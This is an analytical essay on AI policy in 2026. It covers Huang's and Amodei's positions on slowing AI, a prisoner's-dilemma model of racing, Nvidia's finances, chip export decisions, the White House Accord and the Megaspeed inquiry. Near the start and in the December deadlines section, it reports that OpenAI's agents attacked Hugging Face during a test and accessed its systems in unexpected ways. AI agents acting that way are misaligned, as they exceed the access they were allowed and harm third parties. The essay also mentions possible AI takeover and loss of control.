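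Another weakness of Huang's rule about testing before release is that a model can do harm during the test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision to release them. Huang told Klein that the incident revealed two engineering problems, containment and alignment, and that containment should be solved first. That order is sensible, since a properly sealed test environment would probably have stopped the attack. But the danger begins when a company first runs a model, so a company that can't yet seal its test environment has to slow down at that stage too, even if it is in a hurry.

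### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Klein raised the problem of competition by citing a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, replying that nobody was pushing laboratories to release untested products. But competition can put pressure on laboratories even if nobody is urging them to do so.

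Suppose two rivals, Alpha and Beta, split $100 billion in yearly profit. If they move at the same speed, each earns $50 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $20 billion and the other earns $80 billion. A company that races has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident during the year, compared with 2% for a company that slows down. An accident caused by either company costs each of them $100 billion, because customers stop trusting AI and governments restrict the whole industry.

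If both race, each can expect to lose $20 billion a year to accidents on average. If only one races, each loses $12 billion, and if neither does, each loses $4 billion. Subtracting these losses from the profits gives the following results, in billions of dollars:

| | Beta slows down | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha slows down** | Alpha 46, Beta 46 | Alpha 8, Beta 68 |
| **Alpha races** | Alpha 68, Beta 8 | Alpha 30, Beta 30 |

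Alpha and Beta would both rather slow down together, because each ends up with $46 billion if both slow down and $30 billion if both race. But each does $22 billion better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. A company that slows down alone gives up $30 billion in profit and saves only $8 billion in accidents, while its rival also saves $8 billion without giving up any profit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

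In this example, Huang's advice works for a company so far out of control that racing gives it more than a 32% chance of causing an accident. Slowing down alone would save that company more than $30 billion, so it should slow down whatever its rival does. If the chance is between 2% and 32%, both companies would gain from slowing down together, but neither would do it alone. Huang's advice therefore covers a company in obvious trouble, while Amodei was more worried about companies that have some control and are steadily losing it.

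Huang could reply that the example leaves out legal liability. Racing raises a company's own chance of causing an accident by eight percentage points. If a court would make the company pay the public *D* billion dollars in damages for an accident, racing adds 0.08 × *D* billion dollars to its expected costs. Once *D* exceeds 275, that outweighs the $22 billion gain, and each company slows down without any agreement. This is a good argument for liability, which works without a new regulator to set the speed of development.

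The size of the damages is a problem. With a penalty of $100 billion, racing would still be worth an extra $14 billion. Few AI companies could pay $275 billion, and a company that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to care how much more it would owe. Criminal liability partly solves this, since an executive can't avoid prison by putting the company into bankruptcy. Neither kind of liability helps after an AI takeover, when there might be no court left able to enforce a judgment.

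Another possible reply is that customers reward care, but they can judge whether a chatbot makes mistakes much more easily than whether its maker could lose control of the next model. If slowing down cost a company less than $8 billion in profit because buyers preferred a more reliable product, the company would slow down even if its competitors didn't. Banks and hospitals may well buy this way.

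The companies also face each other again with every new model, so Alpha could offer to stay slow for as long as Beta does. That can work if each can see what the other is doing, but it fails if Beta can train a model in secret, which is one reason embedded evaluators matter to Amodei's plan.

Huang told Klein it was new to him that company bosses wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules before they would slow down. The antitrust request makes sense in the example, since a binding agreement would raise each company's result from $30 billion to $46 billion. Huang's suspicion is also reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down may save on research and face less pressure to cut prices. A product liability exemption would be much harder to defend, because it would remove a reason for companies to be careful in the hope that an agreement would replace it.

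Huang's remark about shutting laboratories down goes further than anything Amodei proposed. Such a policy would also solve the two companies' problem if the government applied the same test to both. But Huang made closure depend on the laboratories saying they could not contain their experiments, and a laboratory would be unlikely to say so if it expected the government to close it.

### What Nvidia could lose

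Nvidia depends heavily on AI. For the three months to 25 October, which include the day of the call, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of revenue. The company's annual revenue was $17 billion in 2021, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026).

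The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses brought in the remaining $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a filing with the US financial regulator. Nvidia's newest system was shipping at Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, which all rent out computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's sales depended partly on demand from some of the companies that wanted to slow down.

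In the Stratechery interview, Huang said a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Land, power and the building account for about $15 billion to $17 billion, and the remaining $35 billion to $43 billion or so pays for computing, networking and storage. Nvidia doesn't receive all of the equipment spending, but a single cancelled project of that size could cost the company billions.

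Nvidia had also committed itself to growth. Its supply commitments rose during the quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reported that the company expected revenue to grow by about 75% in the next fiscal year. Nvidia could therefore suffer even if its customers kept buying at the current rate, because it had planned for them to buy far more.

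Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on 14 September. The Straits Times linked that day's fall in technology shares to fear of a slowdown, not to Trump's call. If Nvidia was still worth about $5 trillion, as it was in June, the fall reduced its market value by some $170 billion, more than its revenue for that quarter.

Huang owned about 3.61% of Nvidia in November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). A holding of that size would have lost about $6 billion on paper that Monday. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after news reports about his private life, and also left the board. His resignation did not make him a neutral witness, because a former chief executive who keeps his shares still has a financial interest in the company.

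It is much less clear that pacing would reduce Nvidia's sales. A company that holds back a new model can use its chips to run older ones, and tenfold growth in evaluation would require more chips. Revenue in the quarter that included the September alarm was 20% higher than in the quarter before. This is weak evidence of how a real slowdown would affect sales, since customers order chips well in advance and most of the companies had not yet slowed down. A long pause would be more dangerous for Nvidia, because customers would have less reason to buy chips for training the next model.

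### Weighing what an interested speaker says

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi says Huang is doubtless "talking his book", an investors' term for recommending shares you own. He recommends "bounded distrust", the idea that a biased speaker may choose and slant the facts but will usually avoid certain kinds of outright falsehood, so a listener can still learn something.

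A speaker's financial interest matters most when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Suppose a listener thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent tester would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were not, so hearing the tester say "safe" should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to about 82%. The seller might call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not, so hearing the seller say "safe" should raise confidence only to about 53%. The seller may still be honest, since people who profit from a product often believe in it and would say much the same thing whether or not it were safe.

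Huang's claim that there is no chance of the world ending by 2030 is testimony of this kind, because he gave CBS a number that nobody can check. It deserves little weight coming from him, although the survey of experts suggests that he was close to right about the period. But anyone can check whether his conclusion about liability follows by working through the example of the two companies, and the answer would be the same if Coxon had made the argument. Nvidia's profits don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to look for evidence Huang might have left out, such as the forecasts about AI that came true.

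Some of Huang's statements went against his interest and deserve more weight for that reason. He praised a whistleblower who had attacked one of his customers, and told companies that were out of control to pause. He also said the country might have to close laboratories that use Nvidia's chips, including some the company had helped to finance. His support for more evaluation is harder to classify, since Nvidia would sell the computers for it.

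Anthropic should get the same scrutiny. Its warnings may help sell its shares, so its claims about its models' power need outside confirmation. The tight export controls Amodei calls for would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, just as Huang's efforts to keep access to the Chinese market would have helped Nvidia. Amodei's acceptance of evaluators who may publish embarrassing findings is more like Huang's praise for Coxon, because it could hurt the company. Readers can check the arguments for a joint slowdown and for liability without trusting the people who make them.

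Huang and Amodei agreed on outside auditors, although Huang wanted AI development to go as fast as possible and Amodei wanted to slow it down. Each had some commercial reason to support the idea, since Nvidia would sell more chips and Anthropic had already accepted evaluators that its rivals might find a burden. But neither needed auditors to make his main case, and Huang could easily have dismissed them along with the rest of Amodei's plan.

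## Huang's influence on Trump and US policy after the call

*Trump backed Jensen Huang until the end* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that described Huang as an "influential adviser" to Trump on AI. That description combines access, agreement and influence, which need different evidence. A record of calls and dinners is enough to prove that Huang had access to the president, and the two men's public statements can show that they agreed. Even together, these don't prove influence, which means that Trump thought or acted differently because of Huang. Proving that would require knowing what Trump thought beforehand, showing that he moved towards Huang's position, and ruling out other causes.

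### Huang's access to Trump

The friendship began in 2025, when Trump invited Huang to dinner at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home and private club. In June 2026, Huang told the Associated Press that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" to talk about jobs, industry, national security or winning. Boak reports that shortly before that interview, Trump had Air Force One pick Huang up in Alaska on the way to a state visit to China.

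Huang made the friendship sound less close when he testified under oath. On 1 December, investigators from two House committees asked him how often he and Trump had talked before October. He answered that they had talked a handful of times over a year, generally by phone. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that they rarely texted and never emailed. Both accounts can be true, because "in the middle of the night" describes when the calls took place, not how often. The sworn answer deserves more weight, but by December Huang had a reason to play down the friendship, because the investigators wanted to know how he had used it.

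Huang also said that he generally left wherever he was when Trump called, to speak with him alone. At the All-In Summit, he let an audience listen. This is slight evidence that he expected the call, although he couldn't easily have left in the middle of an interview on stage.

Huang's influence on Trump is hard to prove or disprove because their calls were private. Other Nvidia employees were generally in the room when the two met in person, but not when they spoke by phone. Huang told the investigators that he routinely deleted messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary and his other main contact in the administration. The lack of a written record therefore does not show that Huang gave no advice.

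Nvidia also gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Huang acknowledged that the White House had asked for the company's support. He did not know who made the request but said it was not Trump. A gift of that size may help a company keep its access, but it isn't evidence of what the company asked for or got.

Huang's access had limits. In June, Trump was considering whether the government should own shares in AI companies, which could have affected many of Nvidia's largest customers. Huang told the Associated Press that he had not discussed the idea with the administration and wasn't sure what it was meant to achieve.

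### The chip decisions of 2025

Nvidia's sales to China are the best place to look for influence, because Huang wanted something that the government was refusing. He had opposed export controls, the US rules that limit which chips companies may sell to which countries, since the Biden administration. He argued that a ban would drive China to develop its own chips, and in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure". The Trump administration made four important decisions on them that year:

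- **9 April.** Officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders.
- **14 July.** Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Huang had met Trump a few days before.
- **11 August.** Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China.
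- **8 December.** Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. He excluded the newer Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin.

The April decision came in the same month as the dinner at Mar-a-Lago, so access alone did not get Huang what he wanted. The other three decisions went his way. Trump said of the August terms that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down to 15%, which saved Nvidia $50 million on every $1 billion of sales. That account does not show that Huang persuaded him to allow the sales in the first place.

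Trump had other reasons to allow the H20 sales. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 licences were part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and David Sacks argued that American chips should compete with those of the Chinese company Huawei. The government also stood to collect a share of the revenue. Huang's lobbying probably mattered, since soon after he saw the president, the administration reversed a decision he had openly opposed. It is unclear how much it mattered, because Trump might have traded the chips for magnets anyway.

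### The Accord and the task force

Huang's influence is harder to find on AI safety, because Trump already held the view that Huang supported on the phone. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that on 13 September, the day before the call, Trump played down the risks of AI and rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. Huang could still have strengthened that view on the call.

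On 29 September, fifteen days after the call, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

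*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Accord's terms as voluntary commitments, which are morally but not legally binding. None of the reported terms would slow AI development. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules but doesn't promise any. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was "a start". Sacks was more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

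Huang sat beside Trump at the signing. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said. "Safety is how trust is earned." He had made a similar case at the summit, where he also supported independent evaluators. The Accord's use of outside evaluators is closer to Huang's position than to Trump's on 14 September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. But two days before Huang spoke, Amodei and Altman had both promised to take in outside evaluators. The White House could have taken the idea from any of the three, so the similarity is weak evidence that it came from Huang.

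Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them.

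The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. At that first meeting, the members agreed to ask the president's council of science advisers to evaluate the risks in three areas (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Two of them, cybersecurity and biosecurity, concern harm that people might do with AI. The third is "model control and accountability", which presumably includes whether people can keep control of the models. Trump had called fears of losing that control a hoax a month earlier. Officials who thought the whole subject a hoax would have had no reason to include it, though asking for a report commits them to little, and governments sometimes do it to put off a decision.

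*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". An official warning does not by itself create a legal duty, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may act as if it does.

### Trump's remarks in November

Trump softened his language in early November, when he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He said the dangers were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, but he did not want rules that left the United States far behind China.

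This was less of a reversal than it seemed. Trump had accepted the possibility of guardrails on 13 September, and on the call to Huang he said "We have to be a little bit careful." He also said in September that the Justice Department and other agencies would deal with AI risks if necessary, according to the Chinese report *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (凤凰网, 2026). Huang was calling for the enforcement of existing laws at about the same time. The two men agreed on this, but nothing shows whether either persuaded the other.

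In November, Trump spoke of a danger that people could manage, whereas he had earlier spoken as though there were nothing to guard against. But 凤凰网 noted that it was unclear how much regulation he would accept. His condition about China could also rule out any guardrail that slowed American companies down.

### The December deadlines

The Accord had set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the signatories, and the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

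- **By 31 December 2026,** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In July, OpenAI's agents had accessed Hugging Face's systems in unexpected ways.

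The commitments are easy to meet on paper. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the commitments set no deadline for finishing the audit. The standards are internal, and the company only "aims" to hold a board meeting, without promising to do so. The company also hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that Karpf saw in Anthropic's evaluators.

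Nvidia made the same commitments as the others. It develops AI systems as well as chips, so an auditor could examine those systems, but the published deadlines concern model safety and would not restrict its chip sales.

The government had already taken a much stronger measure in June, when it forced Anthropic's best models off the market by placing export controls on them. Trump also signed an order that month letting the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead, according to Newsday.

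| Measure in 2026 | What it involves | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June | Anthropic closed public access | Yes |
| Order on vetting new models, June | Security review of up to a month before release | No |
| The Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside evaluators, board oversight | No |
| The task force, 4 October | A report to the government within 120 days | No |
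| The deadlines, 3 December | Safety teams, auditors and internal standards | No |

In the months after the call, the companies accepted outside auditors and a timetable, and officials began to study whether people can control AI models. None of the three later measures created a legal duty or limited how fast a company may improve its models. The compulsory evaluators and waiting periods that Amodei wanted were no closer to becoming law. The policy matched Trump's statement to Huang that acting prudently "doesn't mean that we will stop an industry" far better than it matched the word "hoax".

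### The Megaspeed inquiry

In the autumn, chip exports tested Jensen Huang's relationship with Trump more than AI safety had. Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China through intermediaries, focusing on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and Nvidia customer. US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of spying for China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with her. The relationship matters to export controls because someone working for China could have used it to obtain chips or information, or to reach Trump through Jensen Huang.

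Huang denies all of this. In his written statement of 1 December, he said he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy, had never received an official warning about her, and did not believe he had given her confidential information. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

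The House investigators then questioned Huang for more than 11 hours. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for chip sales. When asked whether Alice Huang had made such requests, he answered, "Absolutely not, sir." He also denied talking to her about his conversations with Trump and said he did not recall her being present during any of them.

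On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. Nvidia has developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help identify and locate its chips, but Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept it.

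Senator Andy Kim asked about another route, in which companies rent computing power to users who may have links to China's military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. Limits on where companies may ship chips do little to stop these rentals, because someone in China can use computers in Singapore or Malaysia over the internet.

Many lawmakers were unconvinced. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. The committee's summary found that Huang's testimony appeared to conflict with that of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on several issues, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). Senator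 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complied with the export laws.

Nobody has publicly proved the most serious allegations, which are that Alice Huang spied for China, that Megaspeed diverted chips and that Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler. According to Stanciuc, Blackwell chips turned up in late November at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, but this doesn't establish who sent them or who knew. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department has no evidence that Jensen Huang or Nvidia did anything wrong. That counts in Jensen Huang's favour, although the department is part of Trump's administration and Trump was publicly defending him.

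Another allegation, reported by CBS News, is that Lutnick and a senior official in his department repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news" and is due to testify on 17 December. The allegation bears directly on Huang's influence because Lutnick was one of Huang's two main contacts. Even if it is true, investigators would need evidence that Lutnick acted at Huang's request rather than for his own reasons.

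### Huang's absence and return

Trump stood by Huang throughout the scandal. On 10 November, as it grew, he phoned Huang and urged him to keep his job, according to a New York Times account based on two people briefed on the call. Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation the next day and named Colette Kress interim chief executive, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Urged Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Keep His Job Before Resignation* (2026). The company announced the change on 12 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump called Jensen Huang to keep him at Nvidia* reports that Trump made the call despite at least two intelligence warnings that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang.

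Huang told senators that Trump called him twice more while he was out of the job. If the New York Times is right about the earlier call, the two men spoke at least three times in about two weeks, compared with a handful of times in a normal year.

Trump said that Nvidia's directors had asked him for an assurance on national security before they brought Huang back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*. He joined a call with them to make the case for Huang hours before they voted, according to a Semafor report cited in Raw Story's *White House brags about Trump's meddling* (2026). Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the directors. Huang returned 11 days after resigning, and the White House said Trump had been "totally involved".

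This is the best-documented use of influence in Trump and Huang's relationship, and Trump was the one who used it. Huang's agreement with Trump is also weaker evidence of Huang's own opinions from now on, because Nvidia already needed the president's permission to sell advanced chips in China, and Huang now owes Trump his job as well.

### Trump's remarks on Blackwell chips

On 1 December, the day of the closed-door interview, Trump said that Huang's statement sounded "very truthful" and that Congress should let Huang get back to business. He also suggested that he did not oppose selling Blackwell chips to China once newer ones arrive. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that Nvidia had chips coming that "will make Blackwell obsolete fairly soon". Two days later, Huang told the Senate that older American technology should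 compete abroad where the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable".

Trump's December 2025 decision followed the same logic, since the H200 belonged to the generation before Blackwell. If he keeps applying it, the chips that China is allowed to buy will improve every time Nvidia launches a new generation. A Blackwell chip doesn't become slower when its successor goes on sale, and a Chinese company could make up for using older chips by buying more of them, if it had enough money and electricity.

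The suggestion is hard to reconcile with Trump's warning on the call that opposition to AI might help China. The US lead is mainly in computing power, so selling China better chips could shrink it more directly than waiting a few weeks between models would. Huang answers that China will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones. That may be true in the long run, but without American chips China could still be weaker in the next two or three years, when Amodei expects the greatest danger.

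White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". That policy would not necessarily reserve Blackwell chips for American companies once more advanced chips exist. But Trump's remark was only a suggestion, and he may not act on it.

### Four explanations of Trump's stance

Trump may have opposed a slowdown because of Huang's advice, other advisers, economic interest, his own earlier views, or several of these at once.

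Huang's advice explains Trump's chip policy better than it explains his remarks about AI safety. If Trump had been repeating what Huang told the summit, he probably would not have called the warnings a hoax. Huang had endorsed some regulation in June, and Trump moved closer to that position in November, when he accepted guardrails. But by then the companies had disclosed more incidents, voters had gone to the polls, and Trump's own task force was at work, any of which could have changed his tone.

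Sacks and the other advisers are a more likely source than Huang of the accusation that the warnings are insincere. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, eleven months before Trump called the warnings a hoax. Sacks also had a formal role in the administration, which Huang did not. But presidents tend to choose advisers who already agree with them, so their shared view may only explain why Trump hired Sacks. The task force gave a larger role to security officials, whose job is to look for threats. That may be why its studies include the control of AI models, a subject Trump had dismissed.

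Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, favours **economic interest** as the explanation. According to 凤凰网, he argues that spending on AI is all that supports the American economy and that Trump can't risk the collapse a slowdown would cause. Burry is almost certainly exaggerating when he says nothing else supports the economy, and he is a prominent sceptic of the AI boom who bets on falling prices. But his explanation fits what Trump did. A president worried about investment would reject a slowdown and defend data centres while accepting auditors who cost the companies little. He would also want to calm investors on 14 September, when technology shares were falling.

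Trump's earlier views are the simplest explanation for his opposition to a slowdown. He scrapped the Biden administration's AI policies as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, about three months before the dinner at Mar-a-Lago. That July he published a plan to remove "onerous regulations", and in December he signed an order aimed at state AI laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Huang did not need to persuade him in September 2026 that the industry should keep going. Trump's earlier views don't explain the chip decisions nearly as well, because his administration restricted Nvidia's sales to China in April 2025 and had reversed that decision by July.
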